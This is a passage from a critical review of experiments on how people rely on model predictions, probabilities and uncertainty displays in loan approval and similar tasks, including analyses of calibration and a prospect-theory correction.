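Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied how people use predictions. They ran the experiment in May 2020 with 2,140 lay participants. Of these, 1,100 considered government loans for home improvements, and the other 1,040 considered whether to hold criminal defendants in jail until trial. The US government offers home improvement loans to people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank, so an official has to weigh the risk of default against the good the loan would do. The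 loan setting was hypothetical, as Green and Chen knew of no government that used a model for these loans.

Half of the participants saw a model's default probability for each applicant and half did not. Within each half, about three-quarters approved or refused loans for 30 applicants, and the rest estimated the default risk of 40 applicants. Everyone earned $3, and those who estimated risks could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. Nobody did both tasks, because asking people to estimate risk would have made them think harder about it. Green and Chen instead used the average estimate for each applicant as the risk perceived by the people who decided on that applicant's loan.

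The model made people's estimates much more accurate. The average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% of applicants in the sample who had defaulted, and the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.83. If people's attitude to risk had stayed the same, they should have refused fewer applicants. They refused 22.1% without the model and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

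An official has to judge how likely a default is and then decide whether that risk is acceptable. People who favour such models generally assume that a model improves the judgement of risk and leaves the second step alone. Green and Chen tested this by fitting the chance of refusal to the perceived risk. For a typical participant and applicant, with a perceived risk of *r* percent, their results give these sums for the logistic formula in the first section:

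without the model: *s* = −4.15 + 0.060*r*

with the model: *s* = −3.41 + 0.065*r*

At 38.5%, the average perceived risk without the model, the chance of refusal is 13.7%. At 24.3%, the average with the model, it is 13.8%. The model lowered the perceived risk, but people became so much stricter about any given risk that the two effects cancelled out. If they had judged the 24.3% by their old standard, the chance of refusal would have been about 6%. (All these figures are below the actual refusal rates because some participants were much stricter than the typical one, and some applicants much weaker.)

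Green and Chen write in their abstract that the model "reduced government aid by 8.3%", a figure that comes from a simulation with 4,231 other applicants. They estimated that people would refuse 22.2% of these applicants without the model and 23.2% with it. If the model had improved people's estimates without changing their attitude to risk, people would have refused only 14.9%. The 8.3 is the difference in percentage points between 23.2% and this ideal. Compared with having no model, the model cut aid by only one point.

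Participants didn't seem to notice any change in themselves. Those who had seen the model expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. When Green and Chen asked both groups to divide 100 points among four aims of the loan programme, those who had seen the model gave 39 points to the likelihood of repayment and the others gave 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

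The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the people who decided on loans had the same risks in mind as the people who entered numbers. Someone with no idea of the default rate may enter 40% because it is near the middle of the scale, yet approve most applicants because she expects them to repay. In that case, a model would correct the numbers people enter without much changing what the people who decide believe, and the result would look like a new aversion to risk.

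Green and Chen considered a similar objection and rejected it. The model lowered the estimated risk for 92.3% of applicants, yet the refusal rate rose for nearly half of them. Green and Chen argue that the objection would require the model to have pushed estimates and private beliefs in opposite directions, which they consider implausible. But if the model had no effect on decisions, chance alone would raise the refusal rate for about half of the applicants. The model did have some effect, since participants tended to refuse an applicant less often the more her estimated risk had fallen. Much better predictions clearly did not lead to more loans in this experiment. Greater caution is a plausible but less certain explanation.

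The experiment also doesn't show that the stricter decisions were wrong, because nobody had told participants how many defaults the programme could accept. Still, a government that bought a model to improve its forecasts could end up changing its approval threshold without anyone having decided to. The effect may also depend on the setting. In the court version, people who saw the model became more lenient with defendants they thought low-risk and harsher with those they thought high-risk, and the overall detention rate fell. Green and Chen had run a smaller trial of that version in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020 with 250 new participants, who made almost the same decisions about the same 100 defendants. This suggests the method is reliable, but it doesn't replicate the result for loans.

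### Adding a profit forecast

Readers given a default probability still have to work out what it means for profit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a model does this for them. The model recommended whether to lend to an applicant, and it also showed some participants the expected return in dollars from lending and from not lending.

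The study was a pilot with 121 lay participants recruited through Prolific, a research recruitment website. One group saw only the model's recommendation, a second also saw the expected returns, and a third saw how much weight the model gave to each fact about a borrower. Everyone practised on three peer-to-peer loan applications, learning the correct answer after each, and then decided on 12 more without feedback. Jakubik and colleagues chose the 12 so that the recommendation was right for eight and wrong for four, with two mistakes in each direction. A decision counted as correct if it matched the option favoured by the researchers' estimate of returns, so the results depend on how good that estimate was. Participants earned $1.50 plus four cents per correct decision, so a perfect record earned only about 24 cents more than tossing a coin.

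People who saw only the recommendation followed it 62.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 70.9% for those who also saw expected returns and 62.5% for those who also saw the weights. People also followed correct advice slightly more often with expected returns, about 84% of the time compared with 80% for the recommendation alone. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice therefore shrank from about 18 percentage points to 13, which is the basis for the claim that expected returns made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

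The evidence for that claim is weak. The rise from 62.0% to 70.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With around 40 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 19 percentage points. The share of correct decisions barely changed, from 65.9% with the recommendation alone to 65.5% with expected returns. Over 12 loans, participants gained about a third of a correct decision by following good advice more often and lost about the same by following bad advice more often. Jakubik and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and planned a larger study.

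The extra reliance was mostly on advice to refuse loans. When the model predicted a loss from lending, participants who saw expected returns followed its advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.08). When it predicted a gain, the two groups behaved similarly. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this pattern from prospect theory, which holds that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

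A newer study also suggests that extra detail can make bad advice more persuasive. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. According to that research, AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation. But judging a proposal differs greatly from judging a loan, because a lender can eventually count the defaults.

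### What might cause the misjudgements

**Anchoring** is the pull of a number that people see before they settle on their own estimate. The 2019 experiment comes closest to testing it. Selecting the model's figure in advance made no significant difference to people's scores, although strong anchoring should have drawn them closer to the figure and so improved those scores. Asking people for their own estimate first, which should have weakened the pull, did make them more accurate, but partly because they were learning from the model over time. Their first estimates, made before they saw the model's figure for that applicant, already scored 0.799 on average, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model.

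One participant said that the prediction "served as a jumping off point", which sounds like anchoring, but starting from a forecast is also sensible if it is better than your own. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing participants a number that the participants know is irrelevant and checking whether their estimates still move towards it. None of the three experiments did this, so they only suggest anchoring as a cause.

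People may also mistake **precision for knowledge**, taking an exact figure as a sign that somebody has worked out the answer. Green and Chen could not test this in their experiments because they rounded every prediction to the nearest 10%, so Ana's 9% would have appeared as 10%. Their 2021 results are slight evidence against the idea, since people who saw the model reported no more confidence in their decisions than people who did not. The 2022 pilot offers some evidence for it, because participants tended to follow wrong advice more often when it came with dollar figures. But the figures also add information that the bare recommendation lacks, since an expected loss of $3,000 is a better reason to refuse a loan than an expected loss of $30. A proper test would show the same prediction to some people as "9.2%" and to others as "about 10%".

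Green and Chen designed the 2021 experiment to test for **heightened attention to risk**, and they found it, subject to the reservation about how they measured perceived risk. The pilot gives some support, because expected returns mainly strengthened advice to refuse. If a risk figure makes people reluctant to lend even when it is lower than they had feared, an interval might also make them reluctant. An underwriter who reads "4.8% to 16.2%" for Ana sees that her risk could be as high as 16.2%, while one who reads "9%" does not, although the average risk is the same.

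Immediate feedback lowered people's scores in the 2019 experiment, which suggests that over-trust isn't simply due to the late or missing feedback that lenders can hardly avoid. People who learned each outcome immediately scored 0.779, compared with 0.802 for those who saw only the prediction. After the first outcome, many of them began giving extreme answers, and the rate of 0% answers rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so seeing single outcomes seems to have taught people to make yes-or-no predictions and move away from the model's probabilities.

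People who gave their own estimate first then saw the model's probability for the same applicant, which was a different kind of feedback. Their initial estimates improved sharply after just one loan. Participants thus learned from seeing good probabilities, even though seeing true outcomes misled them. Telling them that 11 of the 50 applicants given a 20% chance of default had defaulted might avoid misleading them, because they can compare a rate with a probability. Neither Green and Chen nor Jakubik and colleagues tried this.

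### People who would rather not know

All three experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people who now use AI every day may treat its advice differently. Professional loan staff may instead give a model too little weight. The researchers also decided what participants saw on the screen, whereas underwriters at work can often choose whether to click on the details.

*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) is a registered trial with 2,500 participants planned for the main part. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their decisions could determine who got real $10,000 loans. They could choose whether to see an explanation of how a model had predicted default, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction itself. Some received a bonus that depended on repayment, while others' pay was unrelated to it.

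The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises a version of the results from December 2025. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. A bonus tied to repayment made people more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, people with the bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those without the bonus. This difference nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details.

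Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, interprets this as wilful ignorance. When explanations revealed that the model marked down borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Those who stood to earn from repayment could avoid that conflict by not looking at the explanation. This would differ from the four causes of over-reliance above, because these people have a reason not to examine the number. Chan tested explanations, and people may feel differently about intervals. But an interval that makes an easy approval difficult is also unwelcome to someone whose bonus depends on the decision, so a lender that puts intervals behind a button can't assume that staff will press it.

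A second experiment removed the question of fairness. A model had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. After learning this, they offered 25.6% less for the explanation, although it should have become more valuable, because they now knew that the label was misleading if the gap was the reason for it. Offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the instructions took participants through this reasoning.

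Underwriters often know something about a borrower that the model does not. To use that knowledge well, they have to find out whether the model has counted the same fact against her, and most of these participants did not see why checking this would help.

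## Intervals, distributions and frequencies shown to lay participants

Participants in the loan experiments described so far did not see how far off the model's figure might be. Researchers have tested displays of this uncertainty mostly outside lending. Of the seven studies in this section, published between 2020 and 2025, only one used credit data, and only for about a third of its participants. In the others, people estimated rents or incomes, looked for skin cancer, identified photographs or bet on playing cards. The results seem to conflict, because some displays made people more accurate while others only made them agree with the model more.

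### A probability helped, a range around it did not

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), the study with credit data, reports two online experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant judged 40 cases of one kind: loan applicants, people in a census or school students. The applicants came from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 cases. Each of the two possible answers was correct in half the cases, so bad risks were far more common than at a real lender. Participants learned the right answer after every case. The model was right on 76% of the credit cases and on more than 80% of the others.

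In the first experiment, 445 people saw either no model output, a yes-or-no prediction, or the prediction with a picture of the probability behind it. Judging by the test statistics, the bare prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, a large effect. The picture added about 0.27 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it did better than roughly 61% of those who saw only the prediction. The second gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

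People did worst on the credit cases, where the model was also weakest. Marusich and colleagues don't report separately how much the picture helped on those cases. With about 50 people in each group, an experiment on credit alone would detect an effect of 0.27 only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about loans than about yes-or-no judgements in general.

The second experiment compared four pictures among 600 people. Some saw a needle on a dial and others a dot plot, and each picture showed either a single probability or a range of probabilities. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully among the four. The groups were large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 standard deviations between a single probability and a range. But everyone saw a picture, so the experiment could not confirm that adding one works better than showing the prediction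 alone.

The picture in the first experiment showed a single probability. For Ana, the first experiment would compare "will repay" with "9% chance of default", and the second would compare "9%" with "4.8% to 16.2%". The probability helped a little, but the researchers detected no further benefit from the range. That fits decision theory, since participants had to answer at once and couldn't ask for more information.

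The ranges also measured something different from Ana's interval. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each person's data, ran the model on all of them and took the range that held 95% of the resulting probabilities. This range shows how much the prediction would change if the person's data were slightly different. It doesn't show how many similar borrowers the lender has seen, so Ana and Ben could get the same range.

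They checked its quality with the Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and reported that a score of about 0.25 separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. But a probability scores below 0.25 whenever it is on the correct side of 50%, so even a badly calibrated model would pass that check. They also warn that using their method without knowing the outcomes would be "reckless and naive", and a lender never knows the outcomes when deciding whether to lend.

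In the first experiment, only seven of the 148 people shown a picture did better than the model, compared with two of the 150 shown only the prediction. As in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, most participants would have scored higher by copying the model. The picture may have helped simply because it made people copy the model more often.

Another experiment can be interpreted the same way. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to name plants and animals in photographs using a model's ranked list of suggestions. People who also saw the probability of each suggestion were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the list. Someone who always chose the first suggestion would have been right 59% of the time.

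### Even a wide distribution brought people closer to the model

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people treat a wide range as a warning and keep more of their own opinion. Each of the 190 participants estimated the rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's estimate for each and could then revise their own, which gave 1,330 responses. One group saw only the model's figure. The others also saw a distribution around it: a narrow bell curve (standard deviation $80), a wide bell curve ($250), a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks.

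People who saw any distribution ended up $49 closer to the model on average than people who saw none (p = 0.004). Those who saw the narrow curve ended up closest, but even those who saw the wide or two-peaked curve ended up closer than those who saw no curve. The differences among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Seeing a curve probably did move people towards the model, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed their first estimates, so chance differences in those estimates may account for some of the $49.

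The experiment cannot show whether anyone's estimates improved, because the apartments were hypothetical and had no true rents. McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand to get the shapes they wanted. They promised bonuses for accuracy but, with no true rents to compare with, paid them to the people whose estimates were closest to the model's. They chose agreement with the model as their outcome to separate the effect of the display from the quality of the model.

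A curve may make the model more credible by making it look more scientific, but the practice round suggests a more reasonable motive. Participants had seen the model miss three rents by $84, $40 and $510, a typical error of about $300 (the square root of the average squared error). Those who then saw only a point estimate had reason to expect errors of that size, whereas even the "wide" curve, with a standard deviation of $250, implied slightly smaller ones. Participants moved closest to the model when they saw the narrow curve, but that curve deserved more suspicion, because an error of $510 is more than six times its standard deviation and should almost never happen.

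McGrath and colleagues also cite an experiment by Leffrang and Müller that found the opposite effect. People forecasting how many hospital beds Covid patients would occupy were less willing to follow a model when its uncertainty was more visually prominent.

### A frequency worked better than a percentage, except on confident mistakes

People may also ignore information given as a percentage that they would use in another form. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 images of skin, three of which showed cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. One group saw no confidence figure. The others saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage, its recalibrated confidence as a percentage, or its recalibrated confidence as a frequency.

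When participants disagreed with the model, only those in the frequency group switched to its answer more often when it was more confident. Neither percentage format had that effect. Recalibration changed the percentages by only about eight points on average, which may have been too little for anyone to act on. Each group also had only about 13 people, so all these comparisons are fragile.

The frequency may have worked because of its odd wording. If the model was 72% confident that a mole was harmless, participants read that it would classify 72 of 100 similar moles as harmless, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be harmless. The second number is roughly the confidence multiplied by itself, so it falls from about 90 to 36 when the confidence falls from 95% to 60%. The wording therefore exaggerated the difference between more and less confident predictions. The statement "9 of 100 similar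 borrowers defaulted" does not exaggerate differences in this way.

Showing the frequency did not stop people from accepting bad advice. Participants whose first answer was right switched to the model's wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases when shown the frequency, 14 of 23 when shown the recalibrated percentage and 8 of 18 when shown no confidence figure. These differences could easily be due to chance.

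The design gave the displays little chance to help here. The model was wrong on three images, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. Most participants also got the third one wrong, so they already agreed with the model. Of the 86 times someone could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one, 80 involved the two images with fairly high confidence. Somebody who used the confidence figures sensibly would often have switched, because a high confidence figure can't warn people that the model is wrong.

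### The same rise in agreement, with and without better answers

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that a display can increase people's reliance on a model while making their decisions worse. In the study, 135 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck", and could change each answer after seeing a model's advice. Each person was given one of three models, which were worse at this than the average person, about as good, or better. Some participants saw only the model's first choice, while others saw all 16 categories shaded by the model's confidence in each.

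Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000. One group had no help. A second saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and a third also learned that the model was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw how often the model was right about similar people. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

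The table compares each display with the model's answer or estimate alone.

| Experiment and display | Agreement or switching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues: probability | Not an outcome | Up by 0.27 standard deviations |
| McGrath and colleagues: distribution | $49 closer to the model | No true rents to compare with |
| Cao and colleagues: recalibrated percentage | Odds of switching to the model about four times as high | No fall in switching to wrong answers |
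| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues: confidence, weak model | Odds of changing answer up 56% | Odds of a right answer down 23% |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues: confidence, strong model | Odds of changing answer down 30% | Odds of a right answer up 14% |
| Behzad and colleagues: overall accuracy | Odds of agreeing up by about a third | 79.6% right, compared with 79.0% |
| Behzad and colleagues: confidence in each case | Odds of agreeing up by about a third | 82.5% right, compared with 79.0% |

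In the income experiment, two displays made participants agree with the model more often, by about the same amount, but only one was clearly associated with more accurate answers. Learning that the model was right 80% of the time made people follow both good and bad advice more often, by similar amounts. For a participant of average age who got eight of the ten practice cases right, the fitted results imply that following good advice more often added about half a correct answer over 40 cases, and that following bad advice more often took away nearly as much.

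Seeing the model's confidence in each case changed which advice people followed. The same typical participant would follow correct advice 97% of the time, up from 93% without the confidence shown. She would follow wrong advice 49% of the time instead of 61% when the model's confidence was low, and 94% instead of 85% when it was high. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so almost all of the improvement came from following correct advice more often.

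Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the model was confident in exactly half of its mistakes. In a well-calibrated model, high-confidence predictions are seldom wrong, so a display might help more than it did here. However, the evidence for an improvement is not strong, because the difference in accuracy across all five groups fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Participants' ratings of how much they trusted the model didn't differ significantly between groups either, even though some groups followed it more than others.

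The confidence display made people switch more with the weak image model but less with the strong one. If it had only made models seem more credible than they are, people should have switched more with both. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who see no confidence figure rely on their general impression of a model, so they follow a strong model even when it is guessing. A confidence figure lets them judge case by case, which helps only if the figure is reliable, and the weak model was the worst calibrated of the three.

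The extra switching has two other possible explanations. The shading showed people the model's second and third choices, so some may have switched to one of those. Each group also had only 20 to 24 people, so a few who changed their minds easily could account for part of the difference. Researchers could test credibility directly by showing some people a picture that looks informative but is the same in every case, though none of these studies did.

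### Doubt about the model is useful only to someone with another source of information

A wide range should make people rely less on a model only if they have something better to rely on. This can be worked out for the rents. Suppose that a participant's own errors are independent of the model's and that neither tends to be too high or too low. To make her combined estimate as accurate as possible, she should give the model a weight of

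*w* = *σ*ₚ² / (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₘ²)

where *σ*ₚ is the typical size of her errors and *σ*ₘ that of the model's. Say her first estimate is $600 from the model's. If she is usually off by $1,000, she should end up $4 from the model when its curve is narrow and $35 from it when the curve is wide. Groups of about 37 people, as in this experiment, could easily miss such a small difference. If she is usually off by only $250, she should end up $56 away with the narrow curve and $300 away with the wide one.

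By this reasoning, people who knew the local market should have reacted more to the width of the curve. McGrath and colleagues could check this because 69 participants had lived in or near Cambridge. Compared with the other participants, they made first estimates that were closer to the model's and revised them less, but their response to width was no clearer. The test was weak because each group included only about 15 of them.

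The 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning did respond, revising their estimates most when they saw the narrow curve. The group was small, but the result suggests that people need both information of their own and the ability to read a distribution. A lender could teach its underwriters to read one, but it couldn't expect customers to know how.

The income experiment fits this account better. People working without the model were right 78.0% of the time, close to the model's 80%, so they probably knew something that could correct its errors. Those who saw the model's confidence in each case scored 82.5%, better than either people or the model alone. In the skin cancer study, participants were right only 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the model's help, well below the model's 80%.

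Earlier work by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) is consistent with this. According to a summary by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, it found that confidence information can help people judge when to trust a model, but improves their accuracy only if they know enough to complement the model.

A display could also show readers where the model tends to fail. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first one's mistakes. They used the tree to sort people into groups and showed participants how often the first model had been right about similar people. On a balanced set of right and wrong predictions, the tree classified 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who saw its figures were right 81.5% of the time. Behzad and colleagues claim that this display helped people judge when to trust the model slightly better than confidence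 scores did, but the difference was not statistically significant. A lender could use the same method to tell an underwriter that the model has been less accurate for thin files like Ana's, which would at least suggest what to ask her for.

### Matching the model's confidence to the reader's

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead an underwriter who combines it with her own judgement. Suppose a model gives many applicants a 9% chance of default. Of those the underwriter worries about, 6% default, and of those she feels good about, 12% default. If the two groups are equally large, 9% is right on average. But she will probably refuse the applicants she worries about and approve the others, even though the others default twice as often.

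Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this a lack of alignment. They measure it with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [ P(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *a*′, *h*′) ], where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

Here *Y* = 1 means the borrower defaults, *a* and *a*′ are the model's estimates of the risk, and *h* and *h*′ are the underwriter's. The error is large if one group of borrowers defaults more often than another although neither the model's estimate nor the underwriter's was higher for that group. In the example, the error is at least six percentage points.

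They tested the idea with a card game and 703 participants, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the model. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw a model's probability of red and could change the guess. The model was well calibrated for everyone, but in one group the researchers rigged the cards that players saw. They showed fewer red cards if the pile held more than the model's probability implied, and more if it held fewer.

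Players in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to recover from a bad first guess. That difference is hard to interpret because players in the badly aligned group had also seen misleading cards. Another group, which saw equally misleading cards, provides a fairer comparison. For these players, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had recalibrated the model separately for each level of the player's own confidence. Recalibration made players about two percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. The evidence for an improvement was strong when their first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong.

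A lender could try the same thing by asking underwriters to record their impression of each applicant before seeing the model's figure, then recalibrating the model separately for each impression. In the example, the screen would show 6% for the applicants who worried the underwriter and 12% for the rest, and she would have to avoid adjusting those figures for her impression a second time.

The lender would also find it harder to get the data. The researchers knew the true share of red cards in every pile, while a lender sees only whether each borrower repaid. It sees no outcomes for refused applicants, who probably include most of the people its underwriters were worried about.

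## Calibrated repayment probabilities: an experiment with 175 participants

Recalibration brings a model's probabilities closer to actual repayment rates, but it improves lending decisions only if the people who see the probabilities respond to the change. Nizri and colleagues tested this with the neural network whose calibration error they had cut from 0.064 to 0.006, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%. They recruited 175 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as bank loan officers.

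Each participant judged 20 applicants drawn at random from a public dataset of about 255,000 loans. For each one, participants read about the borrower and the loan, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve it. They then saw the model's repayment probability, could change their rating, and learned whether the borrower had repaid. Before moving on, they had to recall the prediction and the outcome as an attention check, and rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

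Participants earned $2 plus a bonus that depended on their ratings.

| Rating | Borrower repaid | Borrower defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very likely to approve) | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| 4 | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 cents | +5 cents |
| 1 (not likely to approve) | −10 cents | +10 cents |

The average bonus was only 31 cents. The model was right about 16 times in 20, so someone who gave a 5 whenever it put the chance of repayment above 50%, and a 1 otherwise, would have earned about $1.20. A fifth of the participants saw predictions unrelated to the outcomes, but even if they earned nothing, the others averaged about 39 cents. Most people must have followed the model too little or hedged with ratings near the middle. Almost any change that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their bonuses, whether or not it corrected a misunderstanding.

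### Recalibration alone made no visible difference

Nizri and colleagues compared five versions of the model and showed each one to 35 people.

| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Original | The network's own probabilities |
| Recalibrated | The probabilities after isotonic regression |
| Recalibrated and corrected | The recalibrated probabilities, adjusted for how people are thought to perceive them |
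| Original and corrected | The network's own probabilities with the same adjustment |
| Random | Probabilities like those in the recalibrated and corrected version, but with randomly chosen outcomes |

The random version received the lowest trust ratings. Among the four real versions, trust did not differ significantly, and it did not change significantly between the first applicant and the last.

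To measure reliance, Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between each participant's ratings and the model's predictions, and averaged it over each group. They hoped people's actions would reveal trust that is hard to put into words. With recalibration alone, the correlation was slightly lower than with the original model. In a parallel experiment, 150 other people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Recalibration cut the forecasts' calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but the correlation rose only marginally.

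The experiment is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter, because the original loan model was only mildly miscalibrated. Its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average, and recalibration lowered its Brier score only from 0.142 to 0.137. Someone who sees 84% instead of 90% may well choose the same rating on a five-point scale. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models with much larger errors, such as one that predicts a 5% risk of default when the true risk is 30%.

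The groups were also small. With 35 people per group, the experiment would fail to detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations about four times in five. Marusich and colleagues found an effect of that size when they added a picture of the probability.

A correlation can also stay the same when decisions change. Suppose the original model had put every repayment probability six points too low, and participants adjusted their ratings in exact proportion to the number they saw. Recalibration would have raised all their ratings, so they would have approved more loans. But the correlation would not have changed, because adding a constant to both sets of numbers does not affect it.

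The bonus scheme gave participants little reason to care about calibration either. Gains and losses were equal, so the approval threshold was a 50% chance of repayment, and participants trying to maximize their bonus only needed to know whether an applicant was above or below it. Accuracy stayed almost constant, which shows that recalibration rarely moved an applicant across the threshold. For Ana and Ben's lender, the threshold is 88.2%, and an error of six points can easily make the difference between a profitable loan and a losing one.

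### The correction from prospect theory

Nizri and colleagues had a different explanation for why calibration might not be enough. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight *w* that people give to a probability *p* is

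*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / ( *p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ )^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value, and the further γ falls below 1, the more they distort them. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for US respondents. With that value, people would feel a displayed 90% as about 79%. To calculate this, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195. Their sum is 1.123, which becomes 1.177 when raised to the power 1/0.71, and 0.928 divided by 1.177 is 0.788.

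The correction reverses this. If the true chance of repayment is 90%, the screen should show the number that people perceive as 90%. No simple formula gives that number, but trying values in the weighting function shows that it is 97.0%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximation, which is higher than the exact value for applicants who are likely to repay.

| True chance of repayment | Exact correction | Approximation | Default risk implied by the exact correction |
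|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| 70% | 82% | 85% | 18% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% | 9% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | 3% |

Nizri and colleagues report that their approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average. But the error is much larger near the top of the scale, where a lender's good applicants are. For Ana and Ben, whose true chance of repayment is 91%, the formula gives 100.1%, which cannot be a probability.

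Even the exact correction rests on a doubtful assumption. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) explain in *Supplement to "On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory"* that researchers generally estimate these parameters by asking people what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a lottery ticket. Someone who would swap a 90% chance of $100 for $79 may feel that 90% is less than it is, or may understand 90% perfectly well and dislike the risk of getting nothing. The usual estimates try to separate the weight people give to probabilities from the value they put on money, but neither measures how likely an event seems. Loan officers also have a different task, since they are reading a repayment probability rather than pricing a lottery ticket.

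People also differ in how much they distort probabilities. The value of 0.71 comes from *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017), which surveyed mostly young people in 53 countries. Estimates differed by country and gender, and the lowest was 0.30. If an underwriter takes probabilities at face value, the correction gives her a wrong number. Nizri and colleagues list using a standard value as a limitation and suggest estimating it for each population.

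The correction also depends on how the lender phrases the prediction. If the screen showed default probabilities, the same formula would turn a true 10% chance of default into about 4.5%. The same applicant would have a 97% chance of repaying on one screen and a 4.5% chance of defaulting on another, which add up to more than 100%.

### Closer agreement with the model

People who saw probabilities that were both recalibrated and corrected made decisions that correlated more closely with the model's predictions. In the loan experiment, the difference was statistically significant against the original, recalibrated and random versions, but not against the version that corrected the original probabilities without recalibrating them. In the rain experiment, it was significant against all four. In the conference version of the paper, published in 2026, Nizri and colleagues make the narrower claim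 that the combination beat every version without the correction. They conclude that adjusting probabilities to match people's perceptions encourages people to decide in line with the model.

The loan results don't fit that explanation well. The original and recalibrated probabilities differed by only a few points, so if people misperceive probabilities as prospect theory describes, the correction should have helped nearly as much with the original probabilities as with the recalibrated ones. Instead, it made a negligible difference to the original probabilities. With ten possible comparisons between five small groups, some of this pattern may be due to chance.

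Alternatively, the correction may have worked by spreading the probabilities out. For example, it turns 20% and 90% into about 14% and 97%, which widens the gap from 70 percentage points to 83. Suppose a participant raises her rating by one point for every 20 percentage points displayed, and her own impressions add random variation with a standard deviation of one point. If the displayed probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their correlation with her ratings will be 0.71. If the standard deviation is 25, the correlation rises to 0.78, even though she reads the probabilities in the same way.

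Nizri and colleagues included the random version to check that the displayed numbers alone did not explain the result, and the correlation was lower in that version. But its participants kept seeing outcomes unrelated to the predictions, so they had a good reason to stop following them. A better test would keep the true outcomes and compare the correction from prospect theory with an arbitrary formula that also spreads out the recalibrated probabilities.

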